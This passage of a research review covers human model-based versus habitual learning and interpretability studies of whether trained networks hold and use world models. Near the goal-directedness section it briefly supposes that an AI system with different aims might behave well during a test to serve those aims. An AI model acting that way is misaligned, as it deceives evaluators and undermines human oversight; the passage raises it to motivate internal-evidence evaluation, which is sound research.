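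In the main version, 67 healthy volunteers played 300 trials in each of their first three sessions, all on the same day. In the first session, a reward made them more likely to repeat their choice, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the transition made any difference. By the third session, only ten of the 67 were measurably using a model. The game's speed didn't seem to be the reason, because when the researchers slowed it down for another 20 people, three used a model by the third session.

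The researchers then explained the structure to some of the volunteers and not to others. This table includes only people who had shown no reliable sign of using a model in the third session:

| Group | People | Number using a model in the fourth session |
|---|---|---|
| Heard an explanation | 41 | 21 |
| Heard no explanation | 16 | 1 |

This is better evidence than a comparison between separate experiments, because the researchers tested the same people before and after the explanation and included a group that got only the extra practice. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always plan but sometimes with a wrong model. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tried three planners with incorrect beliefs, and all three explained the uninstructed choices worse than the standard methods did. However, people could hold false beliefs that the researchers didn't test. About half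 of those who heard the explanation still showed no reliable sign of planning.

Players seem to have learned a next-state predictor before they used it to choose. Even in the first session, they took an average of 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a usual transition and 514 after a rare one, which suggests they expected the usual side. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues think the systems that control movement learned to predict the next state before the systems that make decisions used such predictions.

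The same experiment included 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Earlier researchers had found that people with the disorder use model-based choice less, and had linked this to compulsive habits. In this experiment, they were less likely than healthy volunteers to develop model-based choice through practice, but explaining the task's structure helped both groups about equally. People with the disorder may therefore have more difficulty discovering the structure than planning with it.

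### When planning is worth the effort

People may also choose not to plan because it gains them nothing. Akam and colleagues calculated how often the best possible version of each strategy would win in the original two-step task. Planning won on 55.7% of trials and simple model-free choice on 55.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who picked the first symbol at random and learned only about the second choice would have done about as well. Planning helps little in this task because the first choice leads to the wrong pair 30% of the time and the payout probabilities are never very far apart. In the simpler version, where the first choice leads to the expected pair 80% of the time and payouts differ more, planning won on 64.9% of trials and model-free choice on 59.4%.

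Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning earns more reward. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) used a later form of it to test whether people adjust their strategy. A player sees one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. On each planet, an alien hands over some treasure. Suppose a player flies to the red planet in a ship from the first pair and gets a lot of treasure. If the second pair comes up next, a planner takes that pair's ship to the red planet. A model-free chooser has learned only that the first ship was good, which doesn't help with the second pair.

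Held and colleagues divided 140 students into two groups. For 125 trials, one group saw the pair change 80% of the time, which made planning useful. The other group saw the same pair again 80% of the time, so repeating a rewarded choice usually worked. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then completed another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. In these trials, the average model-based weight was 0.79 for the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 for the other group.

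This suggests that people learn when planning is useful and apply what they learned in a new setting. But the evidence depends on the fitted weights. When Held and colleagues looked directly at how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad result, the groups did not reliably differ in the expected way. The students may also have learned to treat the two red-planet ships as interchangeable, without thinking ahead to the planet on each trial. Held and colleagues suggest using brain imaging, or asking people what they did, to tell these possibilities apart.

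Practice can make people either more or less model-based. In the two-step task, they often become more model-based, presumably because they are still working out the rules. Zhu, Syan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, found that people became less model-based as they practised moving a robotic handle through small mazes. Each person attempted each maze ten times. One group of 18 could see the obstacles, and another group of 18 could only feel them.

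A planner fit the first group's movements better than a model-free learner did. The model-free learner fit better for the second group, who had to build up their model of the maze by touch. Mixtures of the two fit better than either alone, and in both groups the model-free share grew from attempt to attempt. This share was also larger in places the person had visited often and in places far from the target, where planning requires a longer search. Among people who could see the maze, those with a larger model-free share moved faster but took longer routes.

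Zhu and colleagues also ran the fitted programs through the mazes on their own. The model-free program did barely better than chance because it seldom reached the target and so had almost nothing to learn from. In the mixed programs, the planner found the target early, and the model-free part could then learn from those successful routes. This fits the old idea that deliberate actions become habits through practice. Planning may be most useful at the start, when there are no successes to repeat.

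### Looking ahead in a board game

The two-step task never requires people to look more than two choices ahead, and they cannot see its structure. A board game shows the whole position and rewards looking further ahead. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) gave both tests to the same kinds of people to study damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. People with such damage often have trouble planning everyday errands.

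The game was Four-in-a-Row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The first three moves alone have 36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840 possible sequences, so nobody can consider them all. Ten patients with damage to this region, eight with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against computer opponents.

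To estimate how each person planned, Holton and colleagues adjusted a program until it played like that person. The program scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a space beside them. It then searches further along the most promising lines of play, drops moves that seem much worse than the best one, and stops after a while. The adjusted program gave estimates of how many moves ahead the person looked, how well they judged positions, and how often they overlooked a pattern.

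The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups and overlooked more patterns. They searched less deeply than the patients with other damage, and less deeply than all the other players combined, but the difference from the healthy group alone wasn't statistically significant. Their judgement of positions wasn't reliably worse. These depths are estimates from a program built on the assumption that people search, and the patient groups were small. Even so, the program describes planning in much more detail than a single model-based weight does, because it separates looking ahead from noticing what is on the board.

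Holton and colleagues gave the two-step task to 30 patients with ventromedial damage, 19 with other damage and 20 healthy people, most of them in middle age or older. None of the groups planned to a detectable extent. Across the groups, people repeated rewarded choices, with no reliable difference between usual and rare transitions. Yet all three groups responded more slowly after a rare transition, much as the uninstructed volunteers had in the experiment with the circles.

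All but one of the patients who played Four-in-a-Row had taken the two-step task about two years earlier. Failing to show a model-based pattern in that task is therefore poor evidence that people can't plan. Holton and colleagues point out that older people generally show less of the pattern, and that the players may have had too little to gain from planning. The tasks also differ in what they demand, since two-step players have to remember hidden probabilities and Four-in-a-Row players have to anticipate an opponent.

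Healthy people also leave things out when they plan. Castanheira and colleagues ran three maze experiments for *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*. People formed a simplified picture of each maze, and how aware they were of an object depended partly on what was near it. A person may therefore plan carefully and still choose badly because they left an important obstacle out of their model.

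### Habits that ignore reward

Researchers have mostly argued about how much people plan, while assuming that the rest of their behaviour comes from model-free learning. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questioned that assumption by reanalysing seven datasets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia.

Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. Each block had two to six pictures, shown repeatedly in a mixed order, and participants saw after each press whether it was correct. They could hold the answers for two pictures in working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps actively in mind, but six were too many. Any slower kind of learning should therefore have shown more clearly with six.

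Each picture had two wrong keys, so it was possible to test whether people learned from their mistakes as a model-free learner would. Suppose the correct key for a picture of a cow is the middle one, and someone has twice pressed the left-hand key and been told it was wrong. If they make another mistake, a model-free learner should be more likely to press the right-hand key, because the two failures have lowered the stored value of the left-hand one. People did avoid their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures. In four of the five data sets with blocks of six pictures, they no longer did so in those blocks. In two of the data sets, people late in a block of many pictures even tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

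Random guessing doesn't explain this, because people who guessed enough to produce that pattern of mistakes would have got far fewer answers right. Collins found that no combination of working memory and standard model-free learning reproduced the pattern. A combination of working memory and a simple habit did. The two slow learners differ in one term:

Model-free: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Habit: H ← H + α(1 − H)

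Q and H each stand for the strength of the link between a picture and a key, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the strength is 0.5, α is 0.1, and the person presses the wrong key. The model-free learner lowers the strength to 0.45. The habit raises it to 0.55, the same as for a correct answer, because the habit depends only on how often the person has pressed that key for that picture.

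A process like this can't learn anything useful on its own, and it performed at chance in Collins's simulations. But working memory helps the person choose correct answers, and repeating them strengthens the habit for those answers more than for the wrong ones. After a while, the habit favours the same choices as a model-free learner would. In tasks with only two options, which many researchers use, the habit and a model-free learner can be almost impossible to tell apart.

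The seventh dataset came from a task in which the feedback was sometimes misleading, so it helped to average over many trials, as a model-free learner does. The combination of memory and habit also best explained those choices, so the result is less likely to depend on the perfectly reliable feedback in the other six datasets.

Collins acknowledges that model-free learning may still exist but have little influence on these tasks, since a combination that includes it as a third process fits the data somewhat worse but can still reproduce the pattern of mistakes. Untested versions of reinforcement learning might also explain the mistakes. There is also considerable evidence that dopamine signals in the brain resemble reward prediction errors, and Collins suggests that some of these signals may support working memory or learning about more abstract choices.

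The tasks also involved a single step, so they can't show whether people plan. They do cast doubt on the usual reading of the two-step task, in which any effect of reward that planning doesn't explain counts as model-free learning. A habit of the kind Collins describes couldn't produce that effect alone, because it would make people repeat losing choices as readily as winning ones. But memory of the last result or a mistaken model of the game could produce it.

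The safest conclusion is that people can plan with a model and often do when they understand the situation and have something to gain. We have no good general figure for how often. The median model-based weight was 0.27 in one group and 0.79 in another playing a game with the same probabilities, so the 39% from the first experiment can't be a fixed property of human minds. The 61% is an equally uncertain measure of model-free learning, because it is whatever remains after researchers account for one particular kind of planner.

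## Do networks trained without a model come to hold one and use it?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent has predictive knowledge, but not that the agent uses it. Wang and colleagues inferred mostly from behaviour that their recurrent network made model-based choices. To learn more, researchers have to look inside trained networks and ask separately whether a network holds a world model, whether that model is accurate, and whether the network uses it to choose its actions.

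### Reading a network's activity and changing it

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact off those numbers. They run the network on thousands of examples in which they already know the fact, such as whether a certain square of a board is empty, and record the activity each time. The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer k, it has a list of weights, w(k), and calculates

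score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the activity, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. If it is usually right on new examples, the activity contains the fact in some form.

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022. They trained a network to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

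The main doubt about probes is that a powerful one may compute a fact rather than read it from the network. The moves of an Othello game determine the position, so a large enough probe could work out the position from a record of the moves even if the network had not. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they check that the same kind of probe does much worse when trained on the raw input or on the activity of an untrained network.

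A probe can also fail merely because of how researchers label the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that linear probes of Othello-GPT gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled each piece by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. They add that when a probe can read several descriptions of the situation from the same activity, its success can't show which one the network uses.

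To test whether a network uses its model, researchers change the network's internal activity and watch what it does. For example, they can add the weights for "empty" to the activity for an occupied square and check whether the network then behaves as if the square were empty. They also try random changes of the same size, because almost any change might alter behaviour.

### A box-pushing agent that forms plans

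In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a single careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. This makes the game a good test of looking ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by a model-free method over 250 million steps. Its network has three main layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board. The network runs through these layers three times before each move and keeps its activity from one move to the next.

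The researchers guessed that a planner would need to represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be one of the four directions or "never". The correct answers depend on the agent's later moves, so a probe that finds them in the network's activations is reading a prediction.

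The probe for a square used only the 32 numbers belonging to that square. With five possible answers, it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban puzzle. It did much better than a probe that received the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several routes grow at once as the network computed, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one puzzle, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. These are selected examples, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments in which the researchers changed the plans.

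For those experiments, they designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and tested 200 puzzles of each of two types. In one type, the agent itself had to walk by either route. In the other, it had to push a box by either route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route:

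| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe's weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between attempts, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the network. But changes based on the probe's weights worked far more often, especially in the third layer, so the agent's choices depend on the plans the probes detect.

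The agent also benefited from extra thinking time, which would not help a list of stored responses. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, the plans in its activity predicted its later actions steadily better. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those that represented their plans more clearly solved more additional puzzles when given time to think.

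### How the network works out where a push will lead

Probes show that the plans exist, but not how the network produces them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this in a separately trained network of the same design. Each of the network's channels holds one number for every square of the board, and they found that many channels have a simple meaning. For instance, a high number in one of the "right" channels means that a box on that square will later move right.

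The network's weights turn these single moves into routes. If a "right" channel is active on one square, the weights also make it active on the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. Other weights let a route turn a corner. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a route from passing through. These negative numbers can also spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

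Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. The weights encode how a push changes a box's position, which is a small part of the transition function P(s' | s, a). The network's implicit world model therefore includes some prediction of next states as well as a representation of the board.

The network also relies on the routes it stores. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold routes and 37 that don't. When they erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

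In another test, the researchers changed the agent's internal activity to try to make it take a different action. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changes based on an earlier probe. The probe had given weight to activity that correlated with the plan but didn't drive behaviour. For box movements, the success rates were close, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

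This is the best evidence so far that model-free training can produce a network that plans with a world model, but it comes from a favourable case. Sokoban has no chance events, and the agent sees the whole board. The network's layout also matches the board, and the network applies the same weights at every square, so it has to learn only once that pushing a box right moves it one square right. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network of a more ordinary design, and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

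The network's planning also differs from the textbook calculation. It usually picks short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and it doesn't seem to add up the penalty for each step and compare totals. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### Directions from a network trained on taxi routes

Networks that learn to continue sequences provide a different kind of test, because they receive no reward. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The networks learned to predict the next direction and never saw a map.

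Between 96% and 99% of the taxi routes the networks gave between new pairs of places used only real streets, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from a network's activations.

Vafa and colleagues argued that choosing a legal next move is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, and play that continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It does this with no information about the board. The researchers therefore compared pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. A network with the right map should accept the same continuations after both routes. The network trained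 on random walks through the city scored 0.50 out of 1, the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on varied shortest routes scored 0.05.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that would make sense of each network's directions. The results included streets that pointed the wrong way or had to pass over other streets. In a practical test, they interrupted the network's routes with detours. At each turn there was a certain chance that they would replace the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely. The table shows how many routes remained valid:

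| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

They found the same pattern in Othello. One network had learned from championship games and another from artificially generated ones, and they scored about equally on the usual tests. But when the researchers forced unusual moves on them, the first immediately began making illegal moves, while the second still played legally almost every time. Expert players and sensible taxi drivers use only a small share of the possible moves and routes, so a network can predict their choices well without learning about the rest.

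Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied in *World Modeling in Transformers*, accepting these failures but explaining some of them differently. They looked inside the network trained on random walks and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. Streets were somewhat harder to recover. In 89.2% of cases, a probe identified the intersection that a legal turn would lead to.

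To check that the network used this map, the researchers edited its activity to place a taxi at a different intersection. The old and new intersections were both one turn from the destination, but the turns were in different directions. In 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. When the researchers inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that turn only 8% of the time.

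Beckmann and colleagues also found activity that encodes the direction of the destination. Setting it to north made the taxi head north. Removing it left the taxi's turns legal but made the network very bad at reaching distant destinations, so following the streets and heading towards a destination are separate abilities in this network.

They traced its errors to losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long and unusual rides, the pattern for the true position can become so weak that the pattern for another intersection overwhelms it, and the network chooses a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

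When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of routes that passed their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score on the paired-routes test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Many failures remained, but in the pairs they examined, the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes even when it failed the test. So the incoherent map drawn from the network's directions is poor evidence that its internal map is incoherent.

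This defence doesn't extend to the other networks. In those trained on shortest and varied shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. These networks had a working compass, which may be enough for ordinary routes. The differences between the networks therefore seem to come mostly from their training data. The training objective also mattered, since a smaller network that also learned to predict its own next internal state encoded the streets better than one of the same size that predicted only the next turn, with 94.8% of the tested turns recovered, compared with 81.9%.

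### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict accurately and still miss the principle that explains its predictions. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns such as the ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law that also covers many other situations. It gives the force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

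Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained one on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had already learned such a law, but its force predictions were poor. The formula that best described them made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used different sets of solar systems.

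This network has a world model of undisturbed orbits, since it can predict them. It seems to lack knowledge in a form that would carry over to a new problem, such as predicting a spacecraft's path after it fires its engine. The test also requires the network to apply what it knows to a new task, so it could fail because the knowledge is absent or because the extra training didn't draw on it. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, also describes the failure as one of internal representation. It notes that the forces didn't emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and argues that a network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, guide which world model it learns.

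Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello networks. After a little training on a new task, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks had learned about legal moves rather than boards. But the taxi network groups intersections by their legal turns and can still tell them apart, so a network that groups boards by their legal moves may also be able to tell the boards apart.

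### What a language model represents about its maze

The networks described so far each learned a single game, city or type of motion. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a maze as a grid of symbols, with separate symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. The model reasoned in text and then chose to move up, down, left or right. It received the updated grid before each move, so it didn't have to remember the maze.

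The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to so full of walls that there were no loops. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on a preference for particular directions or positions.

The researchers recorded the network's activity at the end of the instructions, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict what was on a square from this activity and the square's coordinates. Repeating this for every square gave them a map of the whole maze. A non-linear probe, with a layer of 1,024 units between input and answer, was right about 70% of the time. According to Arghal and colleagues' poster summarising the work, a linear probe was right 20% to 39% of the time, depending on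 the size of the maze.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but their comparison of linear and non-linear probes is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The linear probe adds a contribution from the model's activity to a separate contribution from the coordinates, so any change in the activity shifts its scores by the same amount for every square. It therefore can't use the activity to tell squares apart, and would produce a poor map however the model stored the maze. The non-linear probe can combine activity and coordinates, but it is also large enough to compute some of the map itself.

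The map was imprecise. It correctly labelled most of the squares that held the agent or the goal, but it also put those labels on many nearby squares. In the largest mazes, only 7% of the squares labelled as the goal were correct. When the researchers took only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, they were off by fewer than two steps on average. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to read, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, but the model's next move was easier to read. Perhaps the model no longer needs the whole maze once it has nearly decided what to do.

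Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%. The model therefore represents something about its later moves, but much less clearly than the Sokoban network represents its routes.

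### A mistaken belief or a missing goal

Someone who walks north to a café that has moved south is still trying to get coffee. Someone out for a stroll might also walk north. An observer who knows only the café's new location would conclude that neither is heading there. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know where each person thinks the café is.

For every step, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves in the true maze and the best moves in the map that the probe had decoded. A move that was wrong in the maze but right by the map suggests that the model was pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of where things were. On average across conditions, 57.9% of wrong moves were of this kind, ranging from 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in some of the more open ones.

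That is a sensible way of separating the two explanations, but other figures from the same experiment make the result less certain. In the 15 × 15 mazes, the reported averages imply roughly the following split for every 100 moves:

| | Right by the decoded map | Wrong by the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the true maze | 66 | 13 |
| Wrong in the true maze | 13 | 8 |

The map accounts for about 13 mistakes, but it also makes 13 good moves look like mistakes. If it showed exactly what the model represented, the model must have made those good moves by luck. It's more likely that the probe missed some of what the model represented. A wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance, since there are only four moves to choose from and two of them are often equally good. A useful control would be to count how many mistakes fit maps decoded from other mazes of the same kind.

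The researchers accounted for the blur by allowing several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The maps then explained more of the moves than the true maze did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right, so this improvement is hard to interpret.

The experiment also leaves open whether the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers at once always did. But replacing every layer's activity for the maze's symbols is close to giving the model a different maze, so this result can't show that the decoded map in particular guides the choice. The evidence that this model uses its map is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban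 or taxi networks.

Some mistakes seem to have a cause other than an inaccurate map. When the maze contained a key and a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. In these runs, the model may have represented the goal's location correctly and still moved towards the key.

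### Whether anyone can detect a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food right now. The same run fits all of these descriptions, and they could be refined indefinitely. Some measures score how well an agent's behaviour matches the best way of achieving a proposed goal. Such a measure may count an aimless mouse as seeking a black hole if every path in its maze leads into one, because wandering at random is then as good a way of reaching it as any other.

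Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem of measuring its goal-directedness. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself.

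The objection that a goal has no single correct description is correct, but experiments can still rule some descriptions out, as the devaluation test did with rats. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the useless key, which rules out describing it as aiming only to reach the goal by the shortest path. Anyone who repeats these tests should get the same answer, whatever they think a goal is. Some finer descriptions will always remain untested, but a researcher usually needs to distinguish between only a few.

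The failed experiment also supports only a limited conclusion. Its classifier had to find a pattern shared by the raw weights of hundreds of separately trained networks. The Sokoban researchers trained probes on one network's activity and then confirmed their findings by changing that activity, so they didn't need other networks to store plans in the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, but would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough, because a system with different aims might behave well during a test if doing so served those aims. Evidence from inside the system can help, even if it isn't an objective measure of the system's aims.

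### Explicit models can be inaccurate or unused too

An agent built with a world model may have an inaccurate one or depend on it very little. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of agent with explicit world models, including DreamerV3, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. They gave each model a starting point and a series of actions and had it predict the resulting latent states without further observations. They then compared these predictions with the latent states the same model produced from the real observations.

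When Dreamer and another agent, TD-MPC2, learned from images, they could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The predictions went wrong partly because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and value and propose actions, so that it had to plan with its predictions alone. Its rewards dropped sharply on the pendulum and a similar balancing task, so the removed parts must have been making up for the bad predictions. Versions that received exact positions and speeds instead of images predicted well and lost little reward when they had to rely on those predictions.

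Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also showed why probing for the current state isn't enough to reveal such a fault. They gave a planner perfect information about the current state and added errors only to its predictions of the next one. As the errors grew, the planner's rewards fell, but probes still read the current state perfectly.

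## Can an accurate model be learned in an open environment?

The pendulum in those tests obeys a few fixed rules, yet some agents still predicted it badly. Homes, streets and markets are open environments, too large and changeable for anyone to list their states and rules in advance. In 2019 Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester listed nine challenges that reinforcement learning faces in the real world but seldom in a simulator. For example, a real agent has little data, sees only part of the state, and has to avoid dangerous actions even while learning. Richens and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that if an agent can only be as general as its world model is accurate, then whatever makes the world hard to learn also limits how general any agent in it can be.

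### Errors that build up

A model that predicts one step at a time has to start each new prediction from its last one. Suppose a robot predicts the result of a movement correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets 100 movements in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%:

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
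|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In practice, a model's errors are seldom independent. If a robot wrongly predicts that a glass will stay upright, its next predictions will be about a standing glass, while the real one rolls off the table. But some errors shrink over time. A model that is wrong about where a marble will land in a bowl can still correctly predict that it will end up at the bottom.

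An agent can also look again. If the robot checks the scene after every ten movements, it only has to predict ten at once, and it gets all ten right 90% of the time. V-JEPA 2's planner replans after every action for this reason. Checking doesn't help if the mistake can't be undone, and it helps less if the result takes a long time to appear, a problem that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues include in their list. Someone who turns up the heating, finds the room still cold ten minutes later and turns it up again will be too hot in an hour.

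### More states than anyone could visit

Fifty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen, such as whether a particular cupboard is open, can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵. A robot that visited one combination per second would need about 36 million years to see them all once. So it can't learn the transition function by counting what follows each state.

The robot could learn an accurate model if each fact depended on only a few others. Whether the milk stays cold might depend on whether it is in the fridge, whether the fridge door is shut and whether the power is on. If every fact depends on three others, the robot needs 8 × 50 = 400 probabilities for each action. But it has to find out which three matter for each fact, and in an open environment nobody gives it the list of 50 facts. The game-playing program EMPA received a list of every object, but a household robot has to work out for itself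 that a crack in a jug is worth noticing.

Many facts are also hidden. A full milk carton looks the same as an empty one, so a robot that learns only from the current image may predict a weight halfway between the two, which is wrong for both. It would do better if it remembered seeing someone pour the last of the milk. Zhu points out that memory can help even when the agent sees the whole state, because past events help it identify the rules of its current environment. A robot in a new home may see the oven clearly and still need to use it a few times to learn that it runs hot.

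### Rules that change and people who respond

Suppose the café that was open on 40 of 50 visits cuts its hours and opens on only one morning in five. After ten more visits, two of them successful, the estimated probability that it is open has fallen only from 0.8 to 42/60 = 0.7. Someone who counted only the last ten visits would get the right answer, 0.2. However, if nothing had changed and the true probability were still 0.8, the typical error would be about 0.13 with ten visits and 0.06 with fifty. The best number of visits to count depends on how often the rules change, which the agent also has to learn.

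Other people cause a further problem because they respond to what the agent does. A driver may know from experience that a side road is empty at eight in the morning. If a navigation app makes the same prediction and sends thousands of drivers there, the road fills up and the prediction fails.

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton made a more general argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that in many problems the agent is so much smaller than its environment that it can never represent everything relevant to its decisions. Building larger agents doesn't necessarily close the gap, because the environment contains other agents, which are growing too. Javed and Sutton conclude that an agent should keep learning as long as it acts and use its limited capacity for its present circumstances.

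The premise is hard to dispute for an agent that trades on a stock market. It matters less for a robot that loads a dishwasher, because other people rarely touch the plates it handles.

### Mistakes that more experience may not correct

Confounding occurs when something affects both the action and the outcome, so that the two are associated for a misleading reason. Suppose a model learns about driving from recordings that don't show whether the road was icy. In this invented example, driving slowly halves the risk of a skid on any road, and drivers usually slow down on ice:

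| Road | Slow trips | Skids | Fast trips | Skids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Dry | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |

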